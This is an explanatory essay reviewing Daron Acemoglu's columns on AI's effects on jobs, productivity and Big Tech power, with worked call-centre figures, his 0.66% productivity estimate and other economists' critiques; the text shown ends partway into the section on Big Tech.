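# Daron Acemoglu's columns on AI and Big Tech

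## What are these columns, and what is their central argument?

Daron Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. Since 2019 he has written opinion columns about artificial intelligence and Big Tech, the largest US technology companies, such as Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund who teaches at MIT's business school, co-wrote several of the columns and the 2023 book *Power and Progress*, on which they often draw. Many of the columns come out through Project Syndicate, which publishes commentary and licenses it to newspapers around the world, so the same column can appear in several papers under slightly different dates. For instance, *Two Models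 for Agentic AI* (2025) is dated 28 March in MIT's notice, but the Oman Observer (2025) printed it on 30 March and The Japan Times (2025) on 31 March.

Acemoglu argues throughout the columns that AI's effects on jobs, wages and inequality depend on whether developers build it to take over tasks that people now do or to let people do things they could not do before. In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, Acemoglu (2026) describes himself as an economist who has long argued that such outcomes are "matters of choice, not fate", and adds that the industry has so far leaned much too far towards replacing people. An economic theory and a good deal of history support the idea that technology can go either way. His claim that the industry has chosen badly is a judgement about where companies put their research money, and is harder to check.

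### How automation can lower the demand for workers

The theory comes from Acemoglu's academic work with the economist Pascual Restrepo. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat making any product as a set of tasks, some done by workers and others by capital, meaning machines and software. Automation is the use of machines for tasks that people did before. Its immediate effect is displacement. Fewer tasks remain for people, so the employer needs fewer workers to produce the same output.

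But employers usually automate because the machine is cheaper. Lower costs reduce prices, so customers buy more and have money left over for other things, which raises the demand for people in tasks that machines cannot do. Whether this makes up for the displacement depends on how much the machine saves. Technology can also make new kinds of work for people possible or useful. These new tasks bring workers back into production, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. In their framework, automation always lowers labour's share of income and may lower the total demand for labour even while productivity rises, whereas new tasks always raise both the share and the demand.

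An invented example shows why the size of the saving matters. A call centre employs 100 people at $50,000 each and has no other costs. It buys software that does the work of 20 of them, and it passes all the savings on to its customers through lower prices. Each 1% cut in price brings in 2% more calls.

| | Before | Expensive software | Cheap software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the software, for the old number of calls | none | $0.95 million | $0.10 million |
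| Total cost, for the old number of calls | $5.00 million | $4.95 million | $4.10 million |
| Price | 100 | 99 | 82 |
| Calls | 100 | 102 | 136 |
| Workers | 100 | 82 | 109 |
| Labour's share of costs | 100% | 81% | 98% |

Either program displaces 20 people at first. The cheap one brings in so much new business that the centre ends up hiring. With the expensive one, the centre ends up with 82 workers, because a 1% price cut attracts almost no new customers. The expensive program is an example of what Acemoglu calls so-so automation, which displaces workers but saves so little that productivity hardly rises. It can look impressive to the company because calls per worker go up by a quarter. But total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of what technology adds, goes up by only about 1%.

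The result depends on the assumption about demand. If callers hardly respond to price, the centre employs fewer people even with the cheap software, and any new jobs have to come from what customers buy with the money they save. New tasks could make up for the lost jobs in the bad case, though. If the centre also gave its staff a tool for settling disputes that it used to turn away, and hired 25 people for that work, it would employ 107.

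MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* explains Acemoglu's term "so-so technology" with the example of automated calls at call centres, which are not always more productive than people but cost the company less. He told Fortune (2026) in June 2026 that automation raises productivity only where machines do a task significantly more cheaply or better than people. The same reasoning underlies his 2024 estimate of a 0.66% gain from AI over ten years.

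Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the theory to US industry data and traced the slower growth of employment over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced when he interviewed Acemoglu in July 2026 for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026). Cowen pointed to high American wages, a French study that found no harm to labour's share, and a US labour share that has fallen only from 62% to 60% when pay in company shares is included. Acemoglu answered that studies of firms and sectors clearly show automation lowering labour's share, while economy-wide figures mix its effects with everything else. Where robots took over welding and painting, he said, the wages of the people who had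 done that work fell quite a bit. He also insisted that he is "100 percent not, against automation", but objects to having too much of it and too few new tasks alongside.

Cowen then raised the more awkward point that new tasks often come from machines and computers too. Acemoglu agreed at once. But if the same technology can displace some people and create work for others, nobody can reliably tell in advance which inventions will help or harm, so advice to build more of the helpful ones is hard to follow. His best answer compares carmakers that used similar machines with different results. He said Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers redesigned jobs when they brought in robots, and created many new tasks that American companies did not.

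### How the argument developed, 2019 to 2026

Acemoglu and Restrepo brought this framework to general readers in *The revolution need not be automated*, which the World Economic Forum reprinted in April 2019. Their main example is farming, where machines displaced a huge share of the American workforce from the nineteenth century onwards, while new industries and offices hired people for jobs that had barely existed before, including clerical ones. They argue that this offsetting job creation has been missing over the past three decades. The column reads mostly like a policy lecture, with occasional alarm about "potentially disastrous consequences for society".

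The 2019 column adds to the theory by giving a reason why markets might choose badly. The further automation gets ahead of other approaches, the more profitable it becomes to invest in it, and a handful of large companies with business models close to automation pay for most AI research. This is plausible, but it explains companies' incentives without measuring what they build. In the working paper behind the column, the two economists admitted that "we currently lack definitive evidence" that money is going to the wrong kind of AI (quoted by Somers in *Are we encouraging the wrong AI?*). In the column they are less frank, stating flatly that commercial AI is heading "toward more and more automation".

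The arrival of ChatGPT made the columns' language sharper. In "What's Wrong with ChatGPT?", published in Diplomatic Courier in February 2023, Acemoglu and Johnson discuss generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Cleaners, drivers and some other manual workers will keep their jobs, they write, "but everyone else should be afraid". They argue that customers and investors will lose too. A customer with a burst pipe in the basement will get an "eloquent but ultimately useless chatbot", and investors will suffer because executives cut staff to match their rivals instead of training people to offer a better service.

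They contrast this with Henry Ford's factories, where electrical machinery automated some work, but reorganising the factory around it also created new tasks and thousands of better-paid jobs. This example illustrates their framework well. They also say that Ford saw no sense in mass-producing cars if the masses couldn't afford them. This point is weaker, because although higher wages across a whole economy can raise sales, a single employer who raises wages gets back only a small part of the money and so has little reason to do it. The prediction about customer service has not done well so far either. In August 2026 Acemoglu himself noted that employment there had barely changed, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*.

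In *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, a column probably from April 2024, Acemoglu and Johnson discuss David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics. Ricardo at first thought that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, and the cotton industry seemed to support him. Spinning machines made thread cheap, and because people still wove cloth by hand, weaving became a well-paid trade for several hundred thousand men. Steam-powered looms then moved weaving into factories that needed few workers. No neighbouring trade expanded to employ the rest, and hand weavers' wages fell by more than half. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his main book, writing that if machines could do all of labour's work "there would be no demand for labour".

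The textile industry automated twice, with opposite results for weavers, depending on whether a task next to the automated one still needed people. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the research paper by Acemoglu and Johnson behind the column, adds that wages are unlikely to rise when workers lack the power to push for their share of the gains. In the column, this becomes a warning about tech leaders who "automate first and ask questions later".

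One part of this history fits the thesis less well. The British economy began to create enough good jobs again only when railways took off in the 1830s. An MIT magazine article from spring 2024 lists the work that railways brought, from engineers and conductors to ticket sellers and maintenance crews. People didn't build railways to create these jobs, so many new tasks can appear without anyone aiming for them. Optimists about AI expect roughly the same to happen again. Acemoglu would presumably reply that the weavers waited decades for the new jobs.

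In *Two Models for Agentic AI* (Project Syndicate, March 2025), Acemoglu shifts his focus from jobs to decision-making. An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. He contrasts agents that advise people, leaving them "always in the driver's seat", with autonomous agents that decide for them. He argues that autonomous agents would automate more jobs and also deprive people of practice in making decisions, through which they learn and find purpose.

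His most original argument there is about bargaining. A buyer and a seller both gain from a trade but want different prices, and most people have neither the nerve nor the wish to hold out for the last cent. An agent trained to refuse every compromise would hold out. If everyone had one, each dispute would become a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Such an agent "will never swerve". The argument assumes that owners would keep using the agent after it had wrecked a few profitable deals, when they would have good reason to retrain it. Still, it extends his question about design to people whose jobs are safe.

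By 2026 Acemoglu had settled on the term "pro-worker AI" for the alternative, AI designed to extend what workers can do instead of replacing them. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) argues that AI's potential as a collaborator, which extends human judgement and speeds up learning, is as transformative as its capacity to automate. It defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2026). Acemoglu took the idea to a wider public in The Atlantic on 28 July 2026. MIT's notice of the article, *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026), summarises its argument that forty years of digital technology increased inequality and polarised the labour market, and that AI can avoid a repeat only if society redirects it. Acemoglu had already given this warning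 in the 2019 column, based on the previous three decades, and in his column about the Pope a month before the Atlantic article, based on four decades of digital automation that had "concentrated gains at the top".

### Why he thinks people and machines should divide the work

The opinion site Social Europe published the column about the Pope in June 2026, after Leo XIV had devoted his first encyclical, a letter of papal teaching, to AI. Acemoglu welcomes the encyclical but finds that the Pope "stops short of questioning the prevailing AI design philosophy". The industry aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable tasks, by mimicking people. Acemoglu thinks this approach rests on a mistake, because human and machine intelligence differ in kind. His earlier columns mostly took that premise for granted.

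Acemoglu writes that people learn from very few examples. They form a hypothesis, imagine possibilities and correct themselves by how others react, which is how children learn language. They are bad at absorbing masses of information. AI models need enormous training sets and excel at finding patterns in them, but they have no body and almost no way of learning by trial and error in the physical and social world. He argues that making one imitate the other gives poor results when the two are so different. He gives the example of Phil Jackson, who coached the Chicago Bulls basketball team to its championships in the 1990s and did not tell Michael Jordan to play like Scottie Pippen. AI would likewise support people rather than imitate them. Electricians would work with AI diagnostics, nurses would consult AI about symptoms, and teachers would use it to fit lessons to each pupil. The nurse and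 teacher examples date from the 2019 column.

In his slides for PCAST (2023), the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, Acemoglu also proposes language models that give reliability scores and accurate sources with their answers, let people question their reasoning, and learn from a smaller selection of better data.

A machine that works differently from people doesn't necessarily complement them, although the examples are attractive. A power loom works nothing like a weaver's hands, yet it replaced the weaver. Whether a machine replaces a worker depends on whether it can deliver what the customer pays for at a lower price, by whatever means. The basketball comparison obscures this, because a coach has only one Jordan, whereas anyone can copy software. The outcome also depends on how people use the tool. A school could use personalised lessons to give each teacher more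 time per pupil, or to put sixty pupils in a class.

The premise supports Acemoglu's argument more strongly when combined with the idea of so-so automation. If machines imitate people badly, companies that automate anyway will displace workers and save little, as in the bad case in the call centre. But the argument then depends on how good the models are. Each improvement weakens the complaint that automation barely raises productivity, while also making it possible to automate more jobs.

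### Creativity and the proof of VP ≠ VNP

In the June column, Acemoglu wrote that AI models "have yet to demonstrate genuine creativity". That claim was out of date before the year ended. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and a few hours later OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) calls VP ≠ VNP a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, and says researchers had considered it a warm-up to that problem since the late 1970s.

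The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Each is a sum of products, and each product takes exactly one number from every row and every column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so the work of computing the determinant of a table with *n* rows grows only as a fixed power of *n*. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fixed power of *n* is enough for the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c* > 0, and OpenAI's gives the same expression with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both expressions outgrow every fixed power of *n*, but they are far below the roughly 2^*n* steps of the best known method.

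If a person had done this work, nobody would hesitate to call it creative. Both proofs, as Aaronson understands them, begin with a highly nontrivial "compression" and end with diagonalization, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. He calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", but although experts had known it for as long as the problem had existed, none of them had found a way to apply it to the problem. The proofs also bypass Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme aimed directly at a closely related question. According to the Chinese newspaper report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), Claude found Anthropic's proof and also wrote the paper, and the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur judged that the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

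The earlier success was not a fluke. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson described OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the tables, is exactly 9/4. Some of his colleagues had been extremely confident that it was 2. A machine that only recombined what experts already believed would have had difficulty reaching that answer.

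Right after the remark about creativity, Acemoglu says that models can't learn by trial and error through contact with the world, except "in a limited way when there are clear rewards". He means reinforcement learning, training in which a model is rewarded for scoring well on a chosen measure. Rewards in mathematics are about as clear as they get, because a proof checker such as Lean either accepts a formal proof or rejects it. The November proofs are therefore consistent with his claim about trial and error, but they make his claim about creativity false as written, because he included no such exception there.

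Stretching the exception to cover creativity as well would not be enough to save his argument. A checker can verify a finished proof, but it doesn't indicate which compression to try. Clear rewards may explain how a model learned to search so well, but human mathematicians also learned from proofs that succeeded or failed, and knowing where an ability came from doesn't make it less real. A narrower claim is still open, about work in which success is slow to appear or hard to score, such as calming a frightened patient or noticing why a pupil has stopped trying, because the mathematical results are weak evidence either way about that kind of work.

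Acemoglu had begun to shift before November. In June he told Fortune that models cannot connect non-obvious dots across domains, and in July he told Cowen that he saw no economist using AI to generate ideas they could not have had themselves. By August he was telling Lichtenberg "it's really great, the way proofs are being done", and that only someone with their head in the sand could still call AI a "stochastic parrot", a machine that produces plausible text without understanding. In October, in the exchange collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he granted that models have impressive capabilities and defined intelligence as "general-purpose and holistic". That definition is safer than the remark about creativity, but harder to test, because no achievement in a single field can refute it.

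Acemoglu's economic argument holds without that remark, because neither the call-centre figures nor the case for new tasks depends on whether the software is creative. But whether it is creative does affect how long electricians, nurses and teachers will have something to add to the tools he wants to give them.

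## How large a gain does he expect from AI, and has the estimate held up?

In spring 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity by about 0.66% in total over ten years. He worked out the figure in a research paper, "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", and presented it to general readers in a column, "Don't Believe the AI Hype". Project Syndicate published the column on 21 May 2024, according to the MIT Stone Center, a research centre on inequality and work that he co-directs. In it, Acemoglu recommends a "more modest, realistic outlook" and admits that nobody can say with confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years. He thinks a ten-year forecast is more manageable, because most of the gains in that period must come from existing technology and improvements to it.

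In *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, which The Bhutanese reprinted in full, Acemoglu disputes two forecasts. The bank Goldman Sachs expected generative AI to make global GDP 7% larger over a decade. The McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, thought annual GDP growth could rise by 3 to 4 percentage points until 2040, which over ten years would make the economy roughly a third to a half larger than it would otherwise be. The comparison with McKinsey is a little unfair, because that figure appears to include other automation technologies. McKinsey's 2023 estimate for generative AI alone was 0.1 to 0.6 points a year, though even 0.1 is more than Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.07.

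### How he gets to 0.66%

The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If tasks that make up 5% of all production costs become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 1% fewer resources. In the *Economic Policy* version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) says the theorem applies as long as AI works through savings and productivity improvements on individual tasks.

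Acemoglu bases his estimate of the cost saving on two studies of early AI tools. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave ChatGPT to people doing short professional writing tasks, and the time they needed fell by about 40%. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-service staff resolved about 14% more cases an hour with an AI assistant. The simple average is 27%, which Acemoglu treats as a saving in labour costs. Labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks concerned, so the saving in total costs is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%.

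The share of tasks is also the product of two numbers. According to MIT, the first comes from a study by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere, which found that AI could affect about 20% of US job tasks. The second comes from a study by MIT FutureTech, the Productivity Institute and IBM, which found that companies could profitably automate, within ten years, about 23% of the computer-vision tasks that machines could eventually do. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of tasks, and multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

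Acemoglu then lowers the estimate, because the studies looked at tasks where success is easy to judge. A model can learn to write simple code by testing whether the code works. A model learning to diagnose patients or give financial advice often has no such measure and has to copy existing workers, which leaves it little room to surpass them. He puts about a quarter of the 4.6% in this harder group, and the total falls to about 0.53%. That implies savings of only about 3% of costs on the harder tasks. The figures have changed slightly between versions. The first draft had a ceiling of 0.71%, as the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) shows.

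In the column, Acemoglu writes that investment in AI will make the increase in "GDP growth" a little larger than the productivity gain, "perhaps in the 1-1.5% range". This has to be a total for the decade, not an annual increase, because investment could hardly turn 0.06% a year into 1.5% a year. In a Fortune article three months later, he also wrote of about 1% "within 10 years". The effect on annual growth is therefore 0.1 to 0.15 percentage points.

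### The same calculation with other inputs

Someone can accept Hulten's theorem and still expect a large gain from AI. If AI took on all of the 20% of tasks in Acemoglu's first input and cut their total cost by 30%, the same formula would give a gain of 6%, nine times his estimate and close to Goldman Sachs's 7%.

Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Simon Bunel made a similar calculation in a 2024 paper. Acemoglu's research centre, the MIT Stone Center, presents the two calculations side by side in an online tool, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

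| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Part of these that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs on them | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No single row makes up the tenfold difference. Aghion and Bunel are more optimistic on every one, and the ratios multiply.

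*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026 by economists at Anthropic and elsewhere, uses a similar formula for its modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. By 2030 AI does 4%, 12% or nearly a third of the economy's tasks, and GDP is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% larger than without it, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Total factor productivity rises by 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4% over six years, so even the modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year figure four years sooner. Anthropic has an obvious interest in large numbers, though it doesn't say which scenario is most likely, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

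Acemoglu anticipated the objection that his inputs are too small. In the column he argues that savings far above 27% are implausible, since industrial robots transformed some factories and still cut labour costs by only about 30%. He also doubts that AI will take over much more than 4.6% of tasks, because it is "nowhere close" to performing most manual or social ones. The robot comparison is a reasonable rough check, but robots are expensive to build and install, while software costs little to copy.

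The other argument doesn't address the most important step, the fall from 20% to 4.6%. Leaving out tasks that AI can't do explains why the first input is 20% and not 100%. The fall to 4.6% comes from multiplying by 23%, a figure from a study of the economics of computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a system trained for one job. A general language model can summarise contracts and answer suppliers on the same subscription. Companies will still need time to reorganise around it, so the true share may not be much higher, but a study of vision systems is a weak basis for estimating it.

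### The op-ed on hype

Acemoglu (2024) returned to the estimate more forcefully in *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*, published in Fortune on 6 August 2024, a day after share prices fell sharply. He calls a gain of 0.5% to 0.6% over a decade "nothing to sneer at" but not transformative. He notes that total factor productivity grew by about 2% a year from the 1950s to the early 1970s and has grown by about 0.5% a year since the 1980s. His estimated gain from a decade of AI therefore roughly equals one extra year of growth at the recent rate.

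He mainly argues that hype could wipe out even that gain. Executives who fear falling behind automate processes they should leave alone, resulting in what he calls "so-so automation". Technology companies spend huge sums on ever larger models. An industry "misled by self-appointed AI prophets" neglects what he considers AI's real promise, giving workers reliable information.

There is some evidence that the boom imposes costs on people outside it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve, finds that prices of software and of goods that data centres need, such as memory chips, have risen enough to push up headline inflation. But calling the spending overinvestment assumes that the returns will be small, which is what the forecast is supposed to establish. If Aghion and Bunel are closer to the truth, much of the spending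 will look sensible.

### What he said in 2026

Two years later, Acemoglu's estimate had hardly changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that he expects a productivity gain of about 0.55%, with around 5% of tasks profitably automated. Acemoglu said in this June interview that for really large gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. He also told MIT Technology Review that it is "a losing proposition" to market AI agents as replacements for people (quoted in MIT Stone Center, *AI agents are not your coworkers*).

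He explained the 5% in "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right", an essay in the July 2026 first issue of The Humanist Review of AI. Huxiu published a Chinese translation in October, *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). The essay is more positive about AI than the 2024 pieces and begins by calling it astonishing. Acemoglu expects that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that amount to about 20% of the work in the US economy. He expects companies to automate only about a quarter of that within ten years, judging by how electricity, computers and earlier vision systems spread. The resulting 5% is a share of work, not the share of workers who will lose their jobs, since employers may automate part of what many people do and keep them for the rest.

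Much of the essay explains why the other three-quarters will take longer. New York and London had central power stations in the early 1880s, yet only about half of factories and homes used electricity by the 1920s. Acemoglu also draws on his own experience. After injuring both arms in 1997, he began using the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was already about 95% accurate, and he expected it to improve rapidly. Instead the company changed hands, one owner collapsed in a fraud scandal, and a later one turned to medical and business customers. He thinks speech recognition on personal computers is only slightly better now than in 2000. Even a 1% error rate means proofreading every message, because the wrong word can reverse its meaning.

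This example is a good warning about forecasts but weak evidence about AI in general. It concerns one product that had unusually bad luck, and hundreds of companies now compete to build applications on top of language models.

He also concedes in the essay that models have advanced much faster than he and many others expected. If models can already do more than he assumed, either the 20% should rise or the share that companies adopt should fall enough to offset the improvement. He gives reasons for slow adoption, but most of them also applied in 2024, and he doesn't recalculate the estimate.

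His remark about AGI also goes further than his own figures support. He describes the 20% as simple office work, and automating all of it at a saving of 30% would produce a gain of 6%. Gains of that size need wide adoption and cheap, reliable software. Only much larger gains, such as those in Anthropic's extreme scenario, would seem to require something like AGI.

In the same month as the essay, Acemoglu joined more than 200 economists, executives and researchers in signing an open letter about an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", Fortune reports. His own forecast is much smaller, at 1.5% of GDP, but the letter's practical request was for research and guardrails before such a change arrives, and someone can want those without expecting the change within a decade.

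### What the calculation leaves out

The 27% figure is based on tools from 2023 or earlier, which helped a person with one email or one customer at a time. AI agents now carry out whole projects, so critics can fairly say that the figure is out of date. Acemoglu replies that the early studies overstated AI's benefits by choosing easy, well-defined tasks. Both complaints are right, but the first implies that 27% is too low and the second that it is too high. Settling the matter would require repeating the two studies with current models across a representative sample of the economy, which nobody has done.

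A deeper objection is that adding up savings on existing tasks misses anything new. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the paper claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ones, chiefly faster research. If more fields could make discoveries by using large amounts of computing power, the essay argues, productivity growth might double. Starting from the 0.5% a year in Acemoglu's op-ed, a doubling would add about 5% over a decade, nearly eight times his whole estimate. Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists, also write that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development, and they think it likely that AI will have large and lasting effects on productivity.

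In the column, Acemoglu acknowledges AI's discoveries of new crystal structures and its advances in protein folding, but argues that such breakthroughs are unlikely to be a major source of growth within ten years, because people must still test them and turn them into products. He adds that the industry concentrates on automation and on making money from data instead of creating new tasks for workers.

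The delay is real for drugs and materials, and a proof that VP ≠ VNP doesn't make any factory more productive. But the argument from delay is weaker for better software, which can reach users within days. The remark about the industry also makes the forecast conditional. Acemoglu is estimating what AI will add if companies keep building it as they do now, and he would expect more from the pro-worker AI he recommends.

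Other economists who reject the most optimistic predictions still expect far more than he does. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline. After a decade, that would make GDP a fifth to a third larger than it would be with growth of 2% a year. Official forecasters are closer to Acemoglu. The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in business over the coming decade, which would raise productivity by about 1% in all.

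For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, forecasters and others. They found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would progress. Acemoglu's position since the July essay fits this finding well.

In *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, a Project Syndicate column from February 2026, the filmmaker and technology investor Charles Ferguson (2026) accuses mainstream economists in general of tunnel vision. He argues that they picture smooth, self-adjusting markets and predict gradual improvement while dismissing both extreme benefits and extreme dangers. He imagines them saying "Calm down, we're the adults in the room", and recalls that many of them defended financial deregulation before the 2008 crisis.

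Ferguson doesn't name Acemoglu, and he praises Simon Johnson, Acemoglu's frequent co-author, for an article about how the financial industry captured US policy. Ferguson's charge fits Acemoglu only in part, because Acemoglu predicts gradual improvement but hardly trusts markets to correct themselves. Ferguson offers no estimate, and being wrong about derivatives is poor evidence of being wrong about language models. He also discloses stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, whose value depends on people sharing his view.

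Acemoglu responds to the broader complaint that he is too gloomy by saying that his estimate is disappointing only compared with the industry's promises. "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years," he told MIT.

### Productivity and jobs since 2024

The forecast is for how much AI will have added to total factor productivity by around 2034. Spread evenly over ten years, a 0.66% gain would come to less than 0.2% by the end of 2026, far too little to detect in national statistics.

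Those statistics look healthy, but they don't separate AI's effect from everything else. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter alone, though by only 0.3% in manufacturing. One good quarter means little, and output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment for each worker, an effect that total factor productivity is designed to exclude. Carollo and colleagues tried to separate out AI's contribution, and concluded that its effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread.

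This is evidence against predictions of a boom by now, but much weaker evidence for Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate, because large effects that arrive late would look the same at this stage.

Evidence on jobs is also early. The Federal Reserve economists describe the effects as small and somewhat mixed, with some sign of harm to early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. Brynjolfsson, whose customer-service study supplied part of the 27%, now tracks 4.6 million workers through payroll data. Fortune (2026) reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4% a year, and that other economists contest such measures. Acemoglu calls Brynjolfsson the main scholar showing potential job losses from AI (Fortune, 2026). The decline among young workers could be an early sign that AI will affect more than 5% of work, but it covers one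 age group, and hiring of beginners also falls for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Adoption and paid work done by AI

The inputs to Acemoglu's estimate have changed more. In the 2024 column he cited a 2019 survey in which only about 1.5% of US businesses had any AI investments. By December 2026 a quarter of US businesses were using AI, as were more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math". A business can use AI without investing in it, so the 2019 and 2026 figures aren't strictly comparable. Carollo and colleagues also say that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

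Using AI also doesn't guarantee a return. McKinsey found in "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. That supports Acemoglu's view that companies struggle to turn AI into savings, but only indirectly, since a company can become more productive and pass the whole benefit on to its customers, as the call centre in the earlier example did.

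AI's ability to do paid work has changed the most. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of them. Thirteen months later, Anthropic announced in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

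This is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's argument that savings far above 27% are implausible, at least for work of this kind. If a client accepted the successful projects and paid a person to redo every failed one from scratch, AI would still have done about 41% of the work, assuming the projects are of similar size. Checking all the results and running the model would use up some of the saving. Freelance projects delivered as files are also a small part of the economy, and one unusually well suited to AI.

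Even so, the jump in the index raises the forecast less than one might expect. Replacing 27% with 41% and leaving the other inputs unchanged raises the ten-year gain from 0.66% to only about 1%. If companies also automated the full 20% of tasks, the gain would be about 4.4%. Most of the difference between 0.66% and 4.4% comes from how many tasks companies automate, which the index doesn't measure.

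## Why does he distrust Big Tech, and what does he want governments to do?

How many tasks companies automate depends partly on what the technology industry builds for them, and Acemoglu doesn't trust the industry to build the right things. His distrust predates ChatGPT. In a Project Syndicate column, Acemoglu (2019) compared Big Tech with Soviet central planners because both assumed that pure "rationality" could improve society.

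He made the economic case a year later in *Antitrust Alone Won't Fix the Innovation Problem*, which Project Syndicate published in October 2020, just after the US Department of Justice sued Google over its conduct in search and search advertising. Acemoglu thought such lawsuits overlooked a bigger harm. In his view, a few companies were setting the direction of research for everyone, and they had little interest in technologies that would reduce their own profits. In the text reprinted by Khaleej Times, he recalls that Microsoft had no reason in the 1990s to invest in an alternative to Windows, just as oil companies were never going to lead on green energy.

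He cites a McKinsey estimate that a handful of US and Chinese companies account for up to two-thirds of the world's spending on AI development. Smaller companies have to make products that work with the big platforms, which pushes them in the same direction. Universities are influenced too, since their students want jobs in Big Tech and top academics consult for it or leave to join it.

This is why he calls limiting the companies' size "important, but not enough". Variety in research would also need new companies with different visions, and governments willing to lead. His model is renewable energy, which needed three decades of subsidies and other incentives to catch up with fossil fuels. He ends by warning that "time is running out".

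The Microsoft example also counts against his argument. When a dominant company neglects an idea, another company can pursue it, and Acemoglu mentions that Apple's iPod beat Microsoft's Zune player. OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, was not one of the tech giants, although it relied on Microsoft's money.

### How corporate power is supposed to lead to automation

Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) take a much harsher tone in *Big Tech Is Bad. Big A.I. Will Be Worse*, an op-ed published in the New York Times on 9 June 2023. They warn that Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, could bring about Karl Marx's "dark prophecies" of oligarchs who run politics and keep workers poor.

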